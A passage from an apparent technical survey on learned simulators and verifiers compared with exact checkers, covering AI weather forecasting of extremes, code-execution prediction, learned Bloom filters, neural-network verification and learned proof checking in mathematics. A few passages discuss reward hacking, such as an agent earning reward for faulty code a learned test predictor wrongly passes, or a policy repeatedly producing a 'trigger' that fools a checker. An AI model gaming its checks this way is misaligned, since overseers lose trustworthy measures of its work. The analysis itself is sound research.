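Here Z is the height of a surface of constant pressure, r the distance from the centre, V the speed of the wind around it, g the acceleration due to gravity, and f a measure of the Earth's rotation at that latitude. The storms in ERA5 satisfy this equation, but within about 200 km of the centre the forecasts did not, even when the model had trained on all the data. FourCastNet could forecast a storm's strength fairly well without reproducing a balance that physical models satisfy.

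Sun and colleagues chose FourCastNet, an early model, partly because it takes little compute to train. They expect the same limits in newer models because these learn in a similar way, but the experiment doesn't test this.

### The dispute over record-breaking weather

*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compared three learned models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, with HRES, the high-resolution physical model of the European weather centre ECMWF. It defined a record as any value beyond the 1979–2017 extreme for the same place and calendar month. By that definition, 2020 had 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, although one heatwave can produce many records in neighbouring places.

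Across all weather in 2020, GraphCast and FuXi forecast temperature better than HRES at most lead times (how far ahead a forecast is made), and all three learned models were better on wind. HRES was better on record-breaking weather at nearly all lead times. The learned models predicted too few records and underestimated their intensity, and their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which a record was broken. They also tended to miss the same records, so agreement between several of them is weak evidence that a forecast is right.

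Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* that this comparison is unfair. Networks trained to minimise squared error learn to predict an average. If a day is equally likely to reach 30 or 40 degrees, the best forecast by that measure is 35, which understates the heat whenever 40 occurs. HRES instead simulates one possible course of the weather, so it can predict 40. Zhang and colleagues anticipated part of this problem and also compared forecasts on cases where both models had predicted a record. HRES still did better. Averaging also doesn't easily explain why the gap was widest at short lead times, when the weather is least uncertain.

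Wessel and colleagues compared ensemble forecasts of temperatures over land in 2022. An ensemble is a set of forecasts that represents the range of possible outcomes. They compared two newer learned models from Google, WeatherGen and WeatherNext 2, against ECMWF's physical ensemble, which they used both uncorrected and with a statistical correction like those that weather services apply.

| Ensemble | Improvement over the raw physical ensemble in predicting heat records three days ahead | Heat records hotter than every forecast in the ensemble |
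|---|---|---|
| Physical, raw | – | 39–45% |
| Physical, with statistical correction | 14% | 9–16% |
| WeatherGen | 21% | 11–21% |
| WeatherNext 2 | 24% | 9–17% |

The ranges in the last column cover forecasts from 12 hours to five days ahead.

These results depend on which data the forecasts are judged against. Wessel and colleagues used ECMWF's estimates of current conditions, on which both learned models had been given extra training. ERA5 contains 622,799 heat records for 2022 and the ECMWF estimates contain 795,818, but only 317,268 appear in both. Judged against ERA5, the learned models lost much of their lead, and on some measures the physical ensemble was better. Judged against measurements from 5,778 weather stations, the learned models were again better, by 7% and 10% on records three days ahead.

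The newer study overturns the claim that physical models are always better at predicting record-breaking events, at least for heat. Wessel and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't show that learned models can extrapolate. A temperature that breaks the record in London may be ordinary in Madrid, so the network may have seen similar conditions elsewhere. The high miss rate of the raw physical ensemble also shows that applying the same equations everywhere does not make a simulator reliable.

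### Rain that Dubai had never seen

A learned model can predict an event that is new to one place. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2026) describes a storm in April 2024 that brought about 60 mm of rain in 12 hours to the area around Dubai, where the highest value in the training data was 33 mm. GraphCast and AIFS, a learned model from ECMWF, forecast more than 50 mm five days ahead.

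To find out how GraphCast forecast the heavy rain in Dubai, the researchers briefly retrained it on data that capped rainfall from similar storms elsewhere at 30 mm. They left the Dubai data unchanged. The new forecast for Dubai fell to just over 30 mm, although GraphCast still predicted the winds and pressure correctly. They conclude that GraphCast had relied on strong storms elsewhere instead of extrapolating from weaker ones near Dubai. The experiment clearly shows that training on other regions affects the Dubai forecast. It is weaker evidence against extrapolation, because the altered data trained GraphCast to predict at most 30 mm for such storms. Removing those storms from the data would be a cleaner test.

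A learned simulator can underpredict extreme events even when its training data included stronger ones. GraphCast predicted 30 to 60 mm of rain for five of the heaviest storms of this type between 2020 and 2023, which brought 90 to 100 mm, although its training data included a storm with 126 mm. This is partly because these networks learn large-scale patterns more easily than small-scale ones, and so blur intense local rain.

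### Better cyclone forecasts in 2026

Targeted training data can correct some of these weaknesses. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) found in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* that FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, predicted the positions of about 90% of 41 cyclones from 2025 better than ECMWF's physical ensemble. It still underestimated the strongest winds. Despite extra training on more recent ECMWF data, its storms were about as intense as those in ERA5, which are too weak.

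WeatherNext Cyclones also learns from a database of nearly 5,000 observed cyclones with their measured wind speeds. Alet, Andersson and colleagues (2026) report in *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* that its average position error five days ahead was 230 km in 2023 and 2024, against 370 km for the physical ensemble. Its wind speed forecasts three days ahead were also better than those of HAFS, a specialised American hurricane model, by 3.75 knots on average. Physical models still add information. WeatherNext Cyclones alone did worse than the US National Hurricane Center's usual mix of models at long lead times, but combining it with that mix gave better wind forecasts than the mix alone at every lead time up to five days.

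These results show that a learned simulator can outperform a physical one on dangerous and rare events when the training data cover them. But Alet and colleagues did not withhold the strongest storms from training, so they didn't repeat the experiment in which FourCastNet failed. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) found that Pangu-Weather forecast cyclone tracks better than physical models overall between 2020 and 2024, but did worse on rare storms that abruptly changed direction.

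### Predicting what code will do

Running a program shows exactly what it does on a given input. Developers replace this with a prediction mainly to save effort. A coding agent in training normally works in a container, an isolated environment with the project and the other software it needs. *SWE-World* (2026) notes that many real projects are hard to build or run reliably in containers. It uses language models trained on records of agents in real containers to predict what running the code would produce. These predictions replace the real results when a new agent is trained.

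Meta's FAIR CodeGen team used similar records for another purpose. *CWM* (2025) presents the team's Code World Model, a 32-billion-parameter language model that learned from recorded Python runs and from agents working in containers. The model can simulate a Python program step by step, and the team reports early results in which this helps it reason about code. The later reinforcement learning used tasks with verifiable results, so the model's own simulation did not have to serve as the check.

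Long programs, like long plans, are difficult to simulate because each step is another chance for error. If a model predicts each executed line correctly 99.9% of the time, with independent errors, it simulates 1,000 lines without a mistake only about 37% of the time. A loop can easily execute 1,000 lines. Small errors can also have large effects, because a value off by one may send the program down a different branch.

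Code that looks right but isn't is a particular risk when a network predicts test results instead of running the tests. For example, an agent might write a function that treats every fourth year as a leap year, which is correct for 2024 but wrong for 1900. Running a test on 1900 would expose the mistake, but a network that has seen many similar functions may predict that the test passes. The agent would then earn a reward for the faulty function.

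The amount of harm depends on the predictor. In the experiment by Plesner and colleagues, the larger language model could replace the test runner with little loss, but the smaller one could not. The experiment used short Python problems, and the behaviour of a large project is harder to predict. Even a perfect predictor would miss the bugs that the project's tests miss.

Learned prediction could help most with projects that developers can't run. But the predictor is trained on records from projects that did run, and its accuracy on the others is hard to measure because there are no real results to compare its predictions with.

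## Ways to recover a guarantee

An exact checker's soundness guarantee still holds if a network only generates candidate answers and the checker tests each one before anyone uses it. If the network replaces the checker, developers need another way to catch the network's errors or rule them out.

### Proof search with a kernel at the end

In automated theorem proving, a language model writes candidate proofs and the Lean kernel checks them. This keeps the kernel's full guarantee, but it takes time and is incomplete, because the system can miss proofs that exist.

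In *JURY-RL*, Chen, Fu and colleagues (2026) measured how many correct answers to the 500 problems of MATH-500 they could prove correct, and how long this took. Using Goedel-Prover-V2, an open model with 32 billion parameters, they certified 87.6% of the answers in 324 seconds with up to 16 attempts per problem, and 91.1% in 656 seconds with up to 64. The extra attempts did not make any invalid proof more likely to pass, whereas with a learned verifier each one would have been another chance to accept a wrong answer.

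The same division of labour works outside mathematics. In graph colouring, a program must colour the points of a network so that no two linked points share a colour. An exact checker only has to compare the colours at the two ends of each link. Kambhampati and colleagues report that when GPT-4 judged its own colourings, it rejected correct ones and settled on wrong ones, so the results were worse than with no checking. In software testing, Rajan's language-model judge often approved test repairs that had failed. Gupta and Joshi report that a loop that ran the new tests to decide whether to accept a repair fixed 9 of 11 exploitable tasks for $3.60.

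This design needs a formal specification and a program that checks whether it is met, and writing that program can take a lot of work. The design can't correct a specification that misses what people wanted.

### Learned estimates in plan search

A planner can also use a network inside its search. The A* algorithm from the maze experiments explores states in order of g + h, where g is the cost so far and h is an estimate of the cost still to come. If h never overestimates, the first plan A* returns has the lowest possible cost. A network trained on solved problems can supply h, and a good estimate lets the planner skip most of the states it would otherwise explore.

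The planner still uses the exact action descriptions to compute each next state, so every plan it returns is valid, whatever the network predicts. However, the plan may no longer be the shortest. Suppose the shortest plan has six steps and another has eight. After the first step of the six-step plan, five steps remain, but the network predicts nine, so A* estimates that route's total length as 10 steps. If the network's estimates along the eight-step plan are accurate, A* finishes that plan first and returns it.

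A conventional estimate can limit this loss. Let h_safe be an estimate that never exceeds the true remaining cost, and let w be the largest acceptable ratio between the returned plan's cost and the optimal cost. The planner uses

h = min(h_network, w × h_safe)

This h is never more than w times the true remaining cost. As long as A* revisits a state when it finds a lower-cost path to it, the plan it returns has at most w times the optimal cost. With w = 1.5, A* can't return a plan longer than nine steps for a problem with a six-step solution. A smaller w gives a tighter guarantee but leaves the network less influence over the search.

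Completeness depends on how the planner uses the estimates. If the network only changes the order of exploration, A* will eventually find a plan in any finite problem that has one. A planner that discards states with poor estimates to save memory may discard every route to the goal. Both approaches require the same specification as VAL, plus a cost for each action.

### A small exact filter behind the network

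Developers sometimes want a network to replace an exact structure, usually to save memory. A Bloom filter is a compact structure for testing whether an item belongs to a set, such as a browser's list of dangerous web addresses. It starts as a row of bits, all 0. To add an address, a program computes several positions from its text and sets the bits there to 1. To look up an address, the program computes the positions again. If any of those bits is 0, the address is certainly not on the list. If all of them are 1, the address is probably on the list, but other addresses may have set the same bits.

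A browser can use a Bloom filter to check addresses against a list of dangerous ones. The filter has some false positives but no false negatives, so the browser can rely on the answer "not on the list". In *The Case for Learned Index Structures*, Kraska, Beutel and colleagues (2018) replaced most of such a filter with a network trained to recognise dangerous addresses. The network alone loses the guarantee because it misses some listed addresses. To restore the guarantee, they ran the network on the whole list and stored every address it missed in a small ordinary Bloom filter. The combined system answers "not on the list" only if both the network and this backup filter do. One or the other catches every listed address, so there are again no false negatives.

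This works because the list is finite and known in advance, so developers can find all the network's misses. They can't run a learned proof checker on every possible proof and store its mistakes.

Let F_p be the share of unlisted addresses that the network wrongly flags, and B the false positive rate of the backup filter. An unlisted address causes a false alarm if the network flags it, or if the network passes it and the backup flags it. The combined false positive rate is

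F_p + (1 − F_p) B

Kraska and colleagues tested this on a list of 1.7 million phishing addresses. Their network flagged 0.5% of unlisted addresses and missed 55% of the listed ones. The backup filter also had a false positive rate of 0.5%, so the combined rate was 0.005 + 0.995 × 0.005, or about 1%. The network and backup together took up 1.31 megabytes, compared with 2.04 megabytes for an ordinary Bloom filter with a 1% false positive rate.

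The guarantee against false negatives holds for every address on the list, but the false positive rate is now only estimated from a sample. If people look up addresses unlike those in the sample, the network may flag many more harmless ones. An ordinary filter's false positive rate doesn't depend on what the addresses look like.

In *Optimizing Learned Bloom Filters by Sandwiching* (2018), Mitzenmacher proposed adding another Bloom filter in front of the network. Suppose the filters may use nine bits per listed address, and the network has the error rates above. His formulas then give a false positive rate of 1.3% for an ordinary filter, 0.54% for a network with a backup filter, and 0.24% for a network between two filters. The front filter in this example blocks 78% of unlisted addresses before they reach the network. This also limits the damage from unfamiliar addresses, since even a network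 that flagged everything could cause false alarms on only the remaining 22%. Once the backup filter reaches a certain size, any additional memory should go to the front filter, according to *A Model for Learned Bloom Filters, and Optimizing by Sandwiching* (2019).

The specification is very simple because it is the list itself. Developers' main maintenance task is to rebuild the backup whenever they retrain the network.

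### Proving properties of the network itself

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It uses the relative position, heading and speed of another aircraft to recommend a weak or strong left or right turn, or to report that the aircraft is clear of conflict. An early version stored this advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which is a lot for certified aircraft hardware, so engineers trained 45 small neural networks to reproduce the table in under 3 megabytes. The system must also handle positions between the table's entries, so storing the networks' mistakes in a backup would not be enough.

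Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, proved that statements about neural networks hold over whole ranges of inputs. Each network they checked has 300 neurons that pass on a positive input and turn a negative one into zero. Once we fix which neurons are at zero, the network is linear, and a solver can check it exactly. But there are up to 2^300 combinations. Reluplex starts without fixing any neurons and splits one into its two cases only when it can't make progress otherwise. It either finds an input that violates the statement or proves that none exists.

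Katz and colleagues checked ten properties. For one of them, they tested 42 networks and proved that none ever reports "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, within the stated ranges of distance and speed. Other properties were false. For example, one network was supposed to either repeat its previous advice or report that the aircraft was clear when the vertical separation was large and the previous advice was a weak left turn, but Reluplex found an input for which it did neither. Several checks ran out of time, and one successful proof took about 50 hours. Reluplex also used rounded arithmetic, so its proofs hold only if rounding errors didn't affect the result.

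None of the ten properties stated that the aircraft would avoid a collision. That depends on a series of recommendations and on how both aircraft move between recommendations, which researchers call closed-loop behaviour. In *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian and Kochenderfer (2019) combined bounds on a network's outputs with a model of the aircraft's motion. They proved that networks for similar systems were safe if the aircraft's movement stayed within certain limits, but found potentially unsafe encounters when they relaxed those limits.

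Bak and Tran (2022) analysed the ACAS Xu networks in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*. They found encounters that end in a collision even when they assumed perfect sensors, immediate obedience to every recommendation and an intruder that flies straight. The earlier proofs were correct but covered narrower properties.

Verification tools have improved a great deal since 2017, and the best now settle most of the original ACAS Xu questions in seconds or minutes. The yearly competition VNN-COMP has included an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but its questions about large networks concern small changes to individual images, such as whether slightly brightening a few pixels can change the label. Katz and colleagues proved that the general verification problem is NP-complete, and every known method takes exponential time in the worst case. In 2026,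 verification suits small controllers and narrow questions about larger networks. Frontier language models have many times more parameters than these networks, and a proof that one writes only valid plans would have to cover every possible prompt.

For small controllers, verification has the advantage that all the work happens before deployment, so the network runs at full speed without a runtime checker.

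### Answers that come with a proof

For larger models it is more realistic to check each answer. Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, train a model to give an answer and then convince a fixed verification program that it is right. The program may simply read a proof, or it may ask the model a series of questions. The design has two separate guarantees:

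- Soundness belongs to the program. For every input and every wrong answer, no model can get the program to accept with a probability above a small number s.
- Verifiability belongs to the model. It is the probability that the model's answer passes, averaged over inputs from a given distribution.

Distribution shift can lower verifiability, so the user may not get an accepted answer to an unfamiliar problem, but it can't weaken soundness. If the program uses random questions, repeating the exchange reduces the risk of accepting a wrong answer. With s = 1/2, a wrong answer has less than a one-in-a-million chance of passing 20 independent rounds.

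Amit and colleagues tested the idea on the greatest common divisor, the largest whole number that divides two given numbers. For 84 and 30 it is 6. The proof consists of two integers, here −1 and 3, because −1 × 84 + 3 × 30 = 6. The program checks that this sum is correct and that 6 divides both numbers. Every common divisor of 84 and 30 must also divide the sum, so none can be larger than 6. A model that answered 3 could not supply a proof, since every sum of multiples of 84 and 30 is a multiple of 6.

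They trained small transformers with 6.3 million parameters on pairs of numbers up to 10,000 and tested them on 1,000 new pairs.

| Training | Correct answers | Answers with an accepted proof |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | – |
| Answers and proofs | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Answers and proofs, then reinforcement learning | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Answers and proofs with intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

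On 1,000 pairs, the model in the last row would give 960 answers that the user can rely on without trusting the model. Of the other 40, 26 would be correct and 14 wrong, and the user could not tell which. The model trained on answers alone would make only about two mistakes, but the user could not tell which answers were wrong. Training a model to produce proofs is also harder. Supervised training needs examples of accepted proofs, which an ordinary algorithm supplied here. Reinforcement learning doesn't need these examples, but it took four million training steps, compared with 100,000 for the best model, and it can only start from a model that already produces some valid proofs.

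A short conventional program computes greatest common divisors exactly, so the experiment only shows that models can learn to supply proofs. In theory, interactive proofs exist for every yes-or-no question that a computer can settle with a reasonable amount of memory. But the prover may need an impractical amount of computation, and Amit and colleagues had to train a separate model for each task. People also have to write the verification program and prove it sound. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) points out this reliance on hand-written verifiers and studies learned ones instead. Learned verifiers can be used on more problems, but soundness is no longer guaranteed for every input.

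Reinforcement learning from such a program is essentially RLVR, except that the user of a self-proving model keeps running the program on every answer after training.

### A Lean check on the majority answer

Exact checks can also improve training without reference answers. *JURY-RL* combines them with majority voting, which on its own reinforces popular wrong answers. For each problem, the policy generates eight answers, and a chain of three language models tries to verify the most common one. The first model translates the problem and answer into Lean, the second compares the translation with the original, and the third writes a proof for Lean's kernel to check. If the kernel accepts a proof, answers that match the majority get a reward of 1 and the others get 0.

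If no proof of the majority answer succeeds, the answer may be wrong, or the system may have failed to translate or prove it. Chen and colleagues then reward the more common of the remaining answers. Suppose five answers are 12, two are 15 and one is 7, and Lean can't confirm 12. After GRPO rescales the rewards, the advantages are close to zero for 12, +1.2 for 15 and −2.3 for 7. The update therefore makes 15 more likely without any proof that it is correct. For one model, this fallback applied to 47% of cases at the start and 29% after 400 steps.

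The table shows average scores on nine benchmarks after training on 7,500 mathematics problems.

| Reward in training | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference answers | 35.56 | 31.53 | 43.90 |
| Majority answer, no Lean check | 32.64 | 30.92 | 41.42 |
| Lean check, no reward if it fails | 33.48 | 30.63 | 43.23 |
| Lean check, majority answer if it fails | 28.26 | 30.55 | 34.16 |
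| Lean check, other common answers if it fails | 35.40 | 31.85 | 43.90 |

The results in the last row almost exactly match those from training on reference answers, but the Lean check accounts for only part of the gain over majority voting. For the two smaller models, the fallback contributed more than the check.

Small differences in this table may also be unreliable. As the paper describes them, the second and fourth rows use the same reward, which always goes to the majority answer. Yet their scores differ by 4.4 points for one model and 7.3 for another. Chen and colleagues attribute the lower scores to reinforcing false agreement, but that should affect both rows equally. Either the runs differed in some way the paper doesn't mention, or chance can shift a result by several points.

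The kernel guarantees only that a proof is valid for its Lean statement, which may not match the original problem. Just 84.5% of the answers the whole chain accepted were correct, and Chen and colleagues blame the translation into Lean. The chain was more precise than a language-model judge, whose precision was 75.9%, but it was far from sound. It also accepted fewer of the correct answers, 88.0% compared with the judge's 96.1%. At the start of training, Lean checking added about 200 seconds to each 100-second step, while the judge added 80. The added time falls later because the system stores and reuses its verdicts.

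Checking less often would take less computation but be riskier. In Egashira and colleagues' arithmetic experiments, learning slowed instead of plateauing when an exact checker was used every ten steps, but preventing collapse required using it every two steps. Gupta and Joshi report that even then the policy kept producing the trigger. The trained *JURY-RL* model also answers without the kernel, so its individual answers have no guarantee.

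## Learned checking on unsolved mathematics

An unsolved problem has no known answer to check against, and translating a research proof into Lean can take more work than finding it did. AI systems that work on such problems therefore often use a language model to check their plain-English proofs, as DeepSeekMath-V2 does with competition problems. Expert review or a Lean formalization can later show whether the model's assessment was correct, so research mathematics is well suited to testing whether learned checking gets worse on new problems.

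### Aletheia on 700 open problems

Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, runs a website that collects the hundreds of questions Paul Erdős posed. A Google DeepMind team ran its research agent, Aletheia, on 700 questions the site listed as open. Aletheia writes a proof in ordinary language, checks it with its own verifier and revises it. Feng, Trinh and colleagues report how many answers passed each stage in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (2026).

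| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Open problems attempted | 700 |
| Answers that passed Aletheia's verifier | 212 |
| Passed answers that experts could grade | 200 |
| Flawed | 137 |
| Technically correct | 63 |
| Correct and answering the intended question | 13 |

Of the 63 correct answers, 50 did not address the question as Erdős had meant it, which is a specification error. Eight of the remaining 13 problems already had solutions in the literature, and the solutions to the other five seemed to be new. Feng and colleagues conclude that these problems had stayed open because they were obscure rather than difficult.

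More than two-thirds of the graded answers were wrong. This could be because the verifier got worse on unfamiliar problems, or because few candidate answers were correct, which lowers precision under the selection formula. The verifier in the earlier example accepts 90% of correct answers and 5% of wrong ones. If 2.5% of Aletheia's candidate proofs were correct, about 31.5% of the answers it accepted would be correct, close to the observed result. If it instead accepted 49% of wrong answers, the result would be about the same with 20% of the candidates correct. These cases can't be distinguished from the data because experts graded only the answers that had passed.

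If Aletheia found no correct proof for the 488 problems where nothing passed, it failed on 625 of the problems with a clear outcome. It returned a flawed proof for 137 of those, or 22%. With a sound checker, that figure would be zero. This is a rough estimate for Aletheia as a whole. The verifier's false positive rate for a single proof may be lower, because Aletheia could revise a rejected proof and try again.

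### Ten problems with encrypted solutions

Some open Erdős problems may have no proof. In *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) avoided this by choosing ten questions from their own research that they had already solved, each with a proof of roughly five pages or less. They published the questions in February 2026 and kept their solutions encrypted until 13 February.

The organisers also gave the questions to GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Deep Think. The best answers to questions 9 and 10 were correct or essentially correct, and the one to question 10 was more efficient than the organisers' own. Many of the other answers looked like finished proofs but contained a fatal gap:

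- Question 2 asks for a single function that works for every member of an infinite family. Some attempts chose a different function for each member, which is a much easier problem with a well-known solution.
- The answers to question 7 relied on a false lemma. Shifting every point on a line by the same distance is a counterexample.
- One of the two best answers to question 8 assumed that the edges and corners of a surface have neighbourhoods that don't overlap, although every edge ends at a corner. Abouzaid knew that there had to be a gap, but found it only after a careful reading.

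OpenAI posted an internal model's attempts at all ten problems on 14 February. Its researchers had chosen the best of several attempts at some problems and had used ChatGPT to help with verification. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), dated 20 February, reports that the company at first believed its proof for problem 2 was likely correct, but changed its mind after reading the organisers' comments and other mathematicians' analysis. The company still thought its proofs for problems 4, 5, 6, 9 and 10 had a high chance of being correct.

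Aletheia did better on these ten problems than on the Erdős problems. It released no solution for four of the ten, according to *RMA* (2026), a paper on a different mathematics agent. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) reports that a majority of expert assessors accepted Aletheia's solutions to the other six. The selection formula predicts this improvement for the same verifier at a higher solve rate.

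Aletheia produced both a valid proof and an invalid one for problem 7. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) tested a learned checker on the invalid proof, which contained a well-hidden error. The checker did not accept the proof in nine of ten runs, but marked the flawed step as valid in the other. The paper warns that an unguided checker could easily flag a harmless convention instead of the real error, so it might correctly reject a proof for the wrong reason.

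The organisers did not grade the first batch (*First Proof Second Batch*, 2026), so these counts come from AI developers and the experts who assessed their proofs. For the second batch, the organisers ran four AI systems themselves. Thirty referees assessed the 39 proofs without knowing which system had written them (Adamczewski and Bloom, *FrontierMath Erdős*, 2026). At least one proof passed for seven of the ten problems. The referees judged solutions to six problems by one of the systems, *ProofCouncil* (2026), correct with at most minor revisions and rejected two others.

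### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unnamed internal model, covering 372 groups of related results. The company had given the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant enough, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. About 42% of the main results have Lean proofs, according to the repository's count reported in Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). OpenAI warned that results without a Lean proof could contain errors.

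Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, citing Retraction Watch, reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within 24 hours. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two used. OpenAI revised another 14 to correct proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations. It attributed the discoveries to an internal audit, while Infobae credits outside experts with finding the error behind the withdrawals. These 17 manuscripts are 2.4% of the total, which is a lower limit on the share with mistakes because reviewers had barely started.

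Liu reports a much higher rate in a small sample. OSVerify, a system he helped develop that uses language models to look for errors in proofs, found a substantive mistake in every one of eleven OpenAI preprints about central problems. Experts confirmed the mistakes, which OpenAI's internal review had missed. The main conclusions survived revision, so the faults were in the arguments rather than the theorems. However, the eleven papers are not a random sample of the release, because they all address famous problems.

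Infobae reports that MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but also expects some errors in the proofs, possibly serious ones. He is concerned about the results that have no Lean proof. Mathematicians can use language models to assess these, but somebody still has to check the assessment. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician recounts asking GPT-5.6 Sol about the release. The response described one of the high-profile results as "a serious hallucination". That could be a correct rejection or a false negative, and only expert review or a Lean proof can settle which.

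A Lean proof would have exposed the wrong sign, but it can't show that the formal statement has the intended meaning. In September, OpenAI's claimed solution of one case of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid motion, came with about 230,000 lines of Lean. Liu notes that critics disputed whether the formal statement matched the informal one.

### Error rates on research proofs

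Most of these cases give the precision of the accepted proofs or a count of known mistakes. To measure a verifier's error rates, researchers need a fixed collection of proofs that includes both valid and invalid ones. Liu reports results on three such collections:

- Putnam100 has 58 invalid and 50 valid solutions to problems from the Putnam contest.
- *Hard2Verify* (2025) uses solutions that leading models wrote for very recent olympiad problems. Liu's version has 163 invalid and 37 valid ones.
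- FirstProof-Eval has 59 invalid and 35 valid solutions to the twenty problems in the two First Proof batches.

The judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open model. The researchers deliberately chose a weak model to imitate a stronger one facing problems it can't handle reliably. They compared a single judgement, a vote over 16 judgements, and OSVerify, in which one agent proposes possible errors and a second decides whether each is real. They also trained the second agent with reinforcement learning. Each method could reject at most 5% of the valid solutions. The table shows the share of invalid solutions each method accepted under that limit.

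| Method | Putnam100 | Hard2Verify | FirstProof-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single judgement | 100% | 45.6% | 100% |
| Vote over 16 judgements | 61.6% | 30.8% | 64.1% |
| OSVerify | 29.6% | 15.3% | 42.0% |
| OSVerify with trained second agent | 10.4% | 16.8% | 37.7% |

A rate of 100% means that the method could meet the 5% limit only by accepting everything.

The research proofs were the hardest to judge with every method except the single judgement, which did equally badly on Putnam100. Training the second agent cut the false positive rate by almost two-thirds on Putnam100 but by only a tenth on FirstProof-Eval, whose problems were not in the training data. These results are consistent with learned checking weakening on new problems, but being new to the model was not enough to make a proof hard to judge. Hard2Verify's problems also appeared after the judge model's release, yet the first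 three methods did better on it than on Putnam100.

The samples are also small. With 59 invalid proofs, the 42.0% in the last column could easily be off by 13 percentage points in either direction, and a 5% limit on false rejections allows only one among 35 valid proofs. The three collections differ in subject, difficulty and grading rules. Hard2Verify, for example, counts a step as wrong if it depends on an earlier mistake, even if the step itself is valid.

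*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) builds a benchmark from the referee reports on the second First Proof batch and keeps only the solutions on which the referees agreed. This makes the labels more reliable, but it can unintentionally make the test easier by removing the proofs that human experts found hardest to judge.

### A learned verifier that made no known mistakes

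The best counterevidence comes from *QED* (2026), an open-source system that its developers tested on 18 research projects. Its verifier, which ran on GPT-5.5, judged 214 candidate proofs and accepted 17. Experts in the relevant fields agreed with all 17 acceptances. The developers had separated the agent that writes proofs from the one that checks them, because sharing context had led to circular reasoning.

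The paper calls this a false positive rate of 0 out of 17, but it is a precision of 100%. If nearly all of the 197 rejected proofs were wrong, the false positive rate was probably below 2%, although several attempts at one problem are not independent tests. With only 17 accepted proofs, the true error rate among accepted proofs could still be as high as 16%.

QED's result is still far better than Aletheia's 137 flawed answers out of 200. Learned checking on research problems can evidently be quite precise. QED's verifier may have been stricter, and its problems came from selected projects instead of a long list of old questions. The number of correct proofs the verifier rejected is unknown, so it may have achieved this precision by rejecting many of them.

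Newer judges can still miss errors in new work. Liu and two colleagues used AI to write a proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a number theory question that had been open for over 55 years. Twelve rounds of checks with Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra found no errors in an early draft. OSVerify, running on an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, then found one. This is a success story from one of OSVerify's developers and gives no error rate, but it shows that repeated approval by leading models is weak evidence that a research proof is complete.

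### GPT-6 Astra on known and open problems

FrontierMath is a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems with known final answers, and Tier 4 is its hardest part. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) notes that an AI-assisted review in May 2026 flagged fatal errors in about a third of the FrontierMath problems. The research institute Epoch AI released a corrected Tier 4 in June. QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected set.

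Adamczewski and Bloom tested a pre-release version of the same model on 68 open conjectures from the Erdős collection. It had one attempt at each, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. It solved two, proving one conjecture and disproving the other. Four other leading models solved none.

Exact programs graded both tests, so the gap between 97.6% and 3% doesn't measure learned checking. FrontierMath compares the model's final answer with a known one. In the Erdős test, a solution counted only if Comparator, the Lean tool for checking possibly dishonest proofs, accepted it. Learned checking could have affected the scores only through the model's own judgement of which ideas to pursue.

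Difficulty is a simpler explanation. Bloom chose the conjectures because they seemed the hardest and most interesting ones left, and mathematicians had failed for decades to settle many of them. Somebody had already solved every FrontierMath problem. The Erdős test also required a complete formal proof instead of a final answer, so a model could find a correct argument and still fail to write it in Lean. Some arguments depend on standard theorems that Lean's mathematical library lacks, and the model would have to prove those too.

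The budget also mattered. In further attempts, many with larger budgets, Astra solved three more of the conjectures, one of them at a cost of $617. All attempts together cost more than $220,000, and 63 conjectures remained unsolved.

In the main test, 66 attempts ran out of money without a proof that Lean accepted, so no mathematician had to read a wrong proof from them. Aletheia's verifier, by contrast, passed 137 flawed answers on to experts. The two runs used different models and problems of different difficulty, so we can't attribute the whole difference to Lean, but a learned verifier would probably have let through some of Astra's failed proofs.

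Exact checks work better for some open problems than for others. Epoch also has a collection of open problems whose solutions are concrete objects, such as graphs, and each problem has a hand-written checking program. Epoch removed two of the problems in July 2026 because their programs might have missed correct solutions.

### Separating novelty from difficulty

A verifier can do badly on open problems for three reasons. First, if few of the candidate proofs are correct, precision falls even when the verifier's error rates stay the same. Second, the error rates may rise because the problems are harder. Zhou and colleagues found in *Variation in Verification* that false rejections rise with difficulty even on problems with known answers. Third, the error rates may rise because the problems are unlike those in the verifier's training data. Only in the third case does novelty itself weaken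 learned checking.

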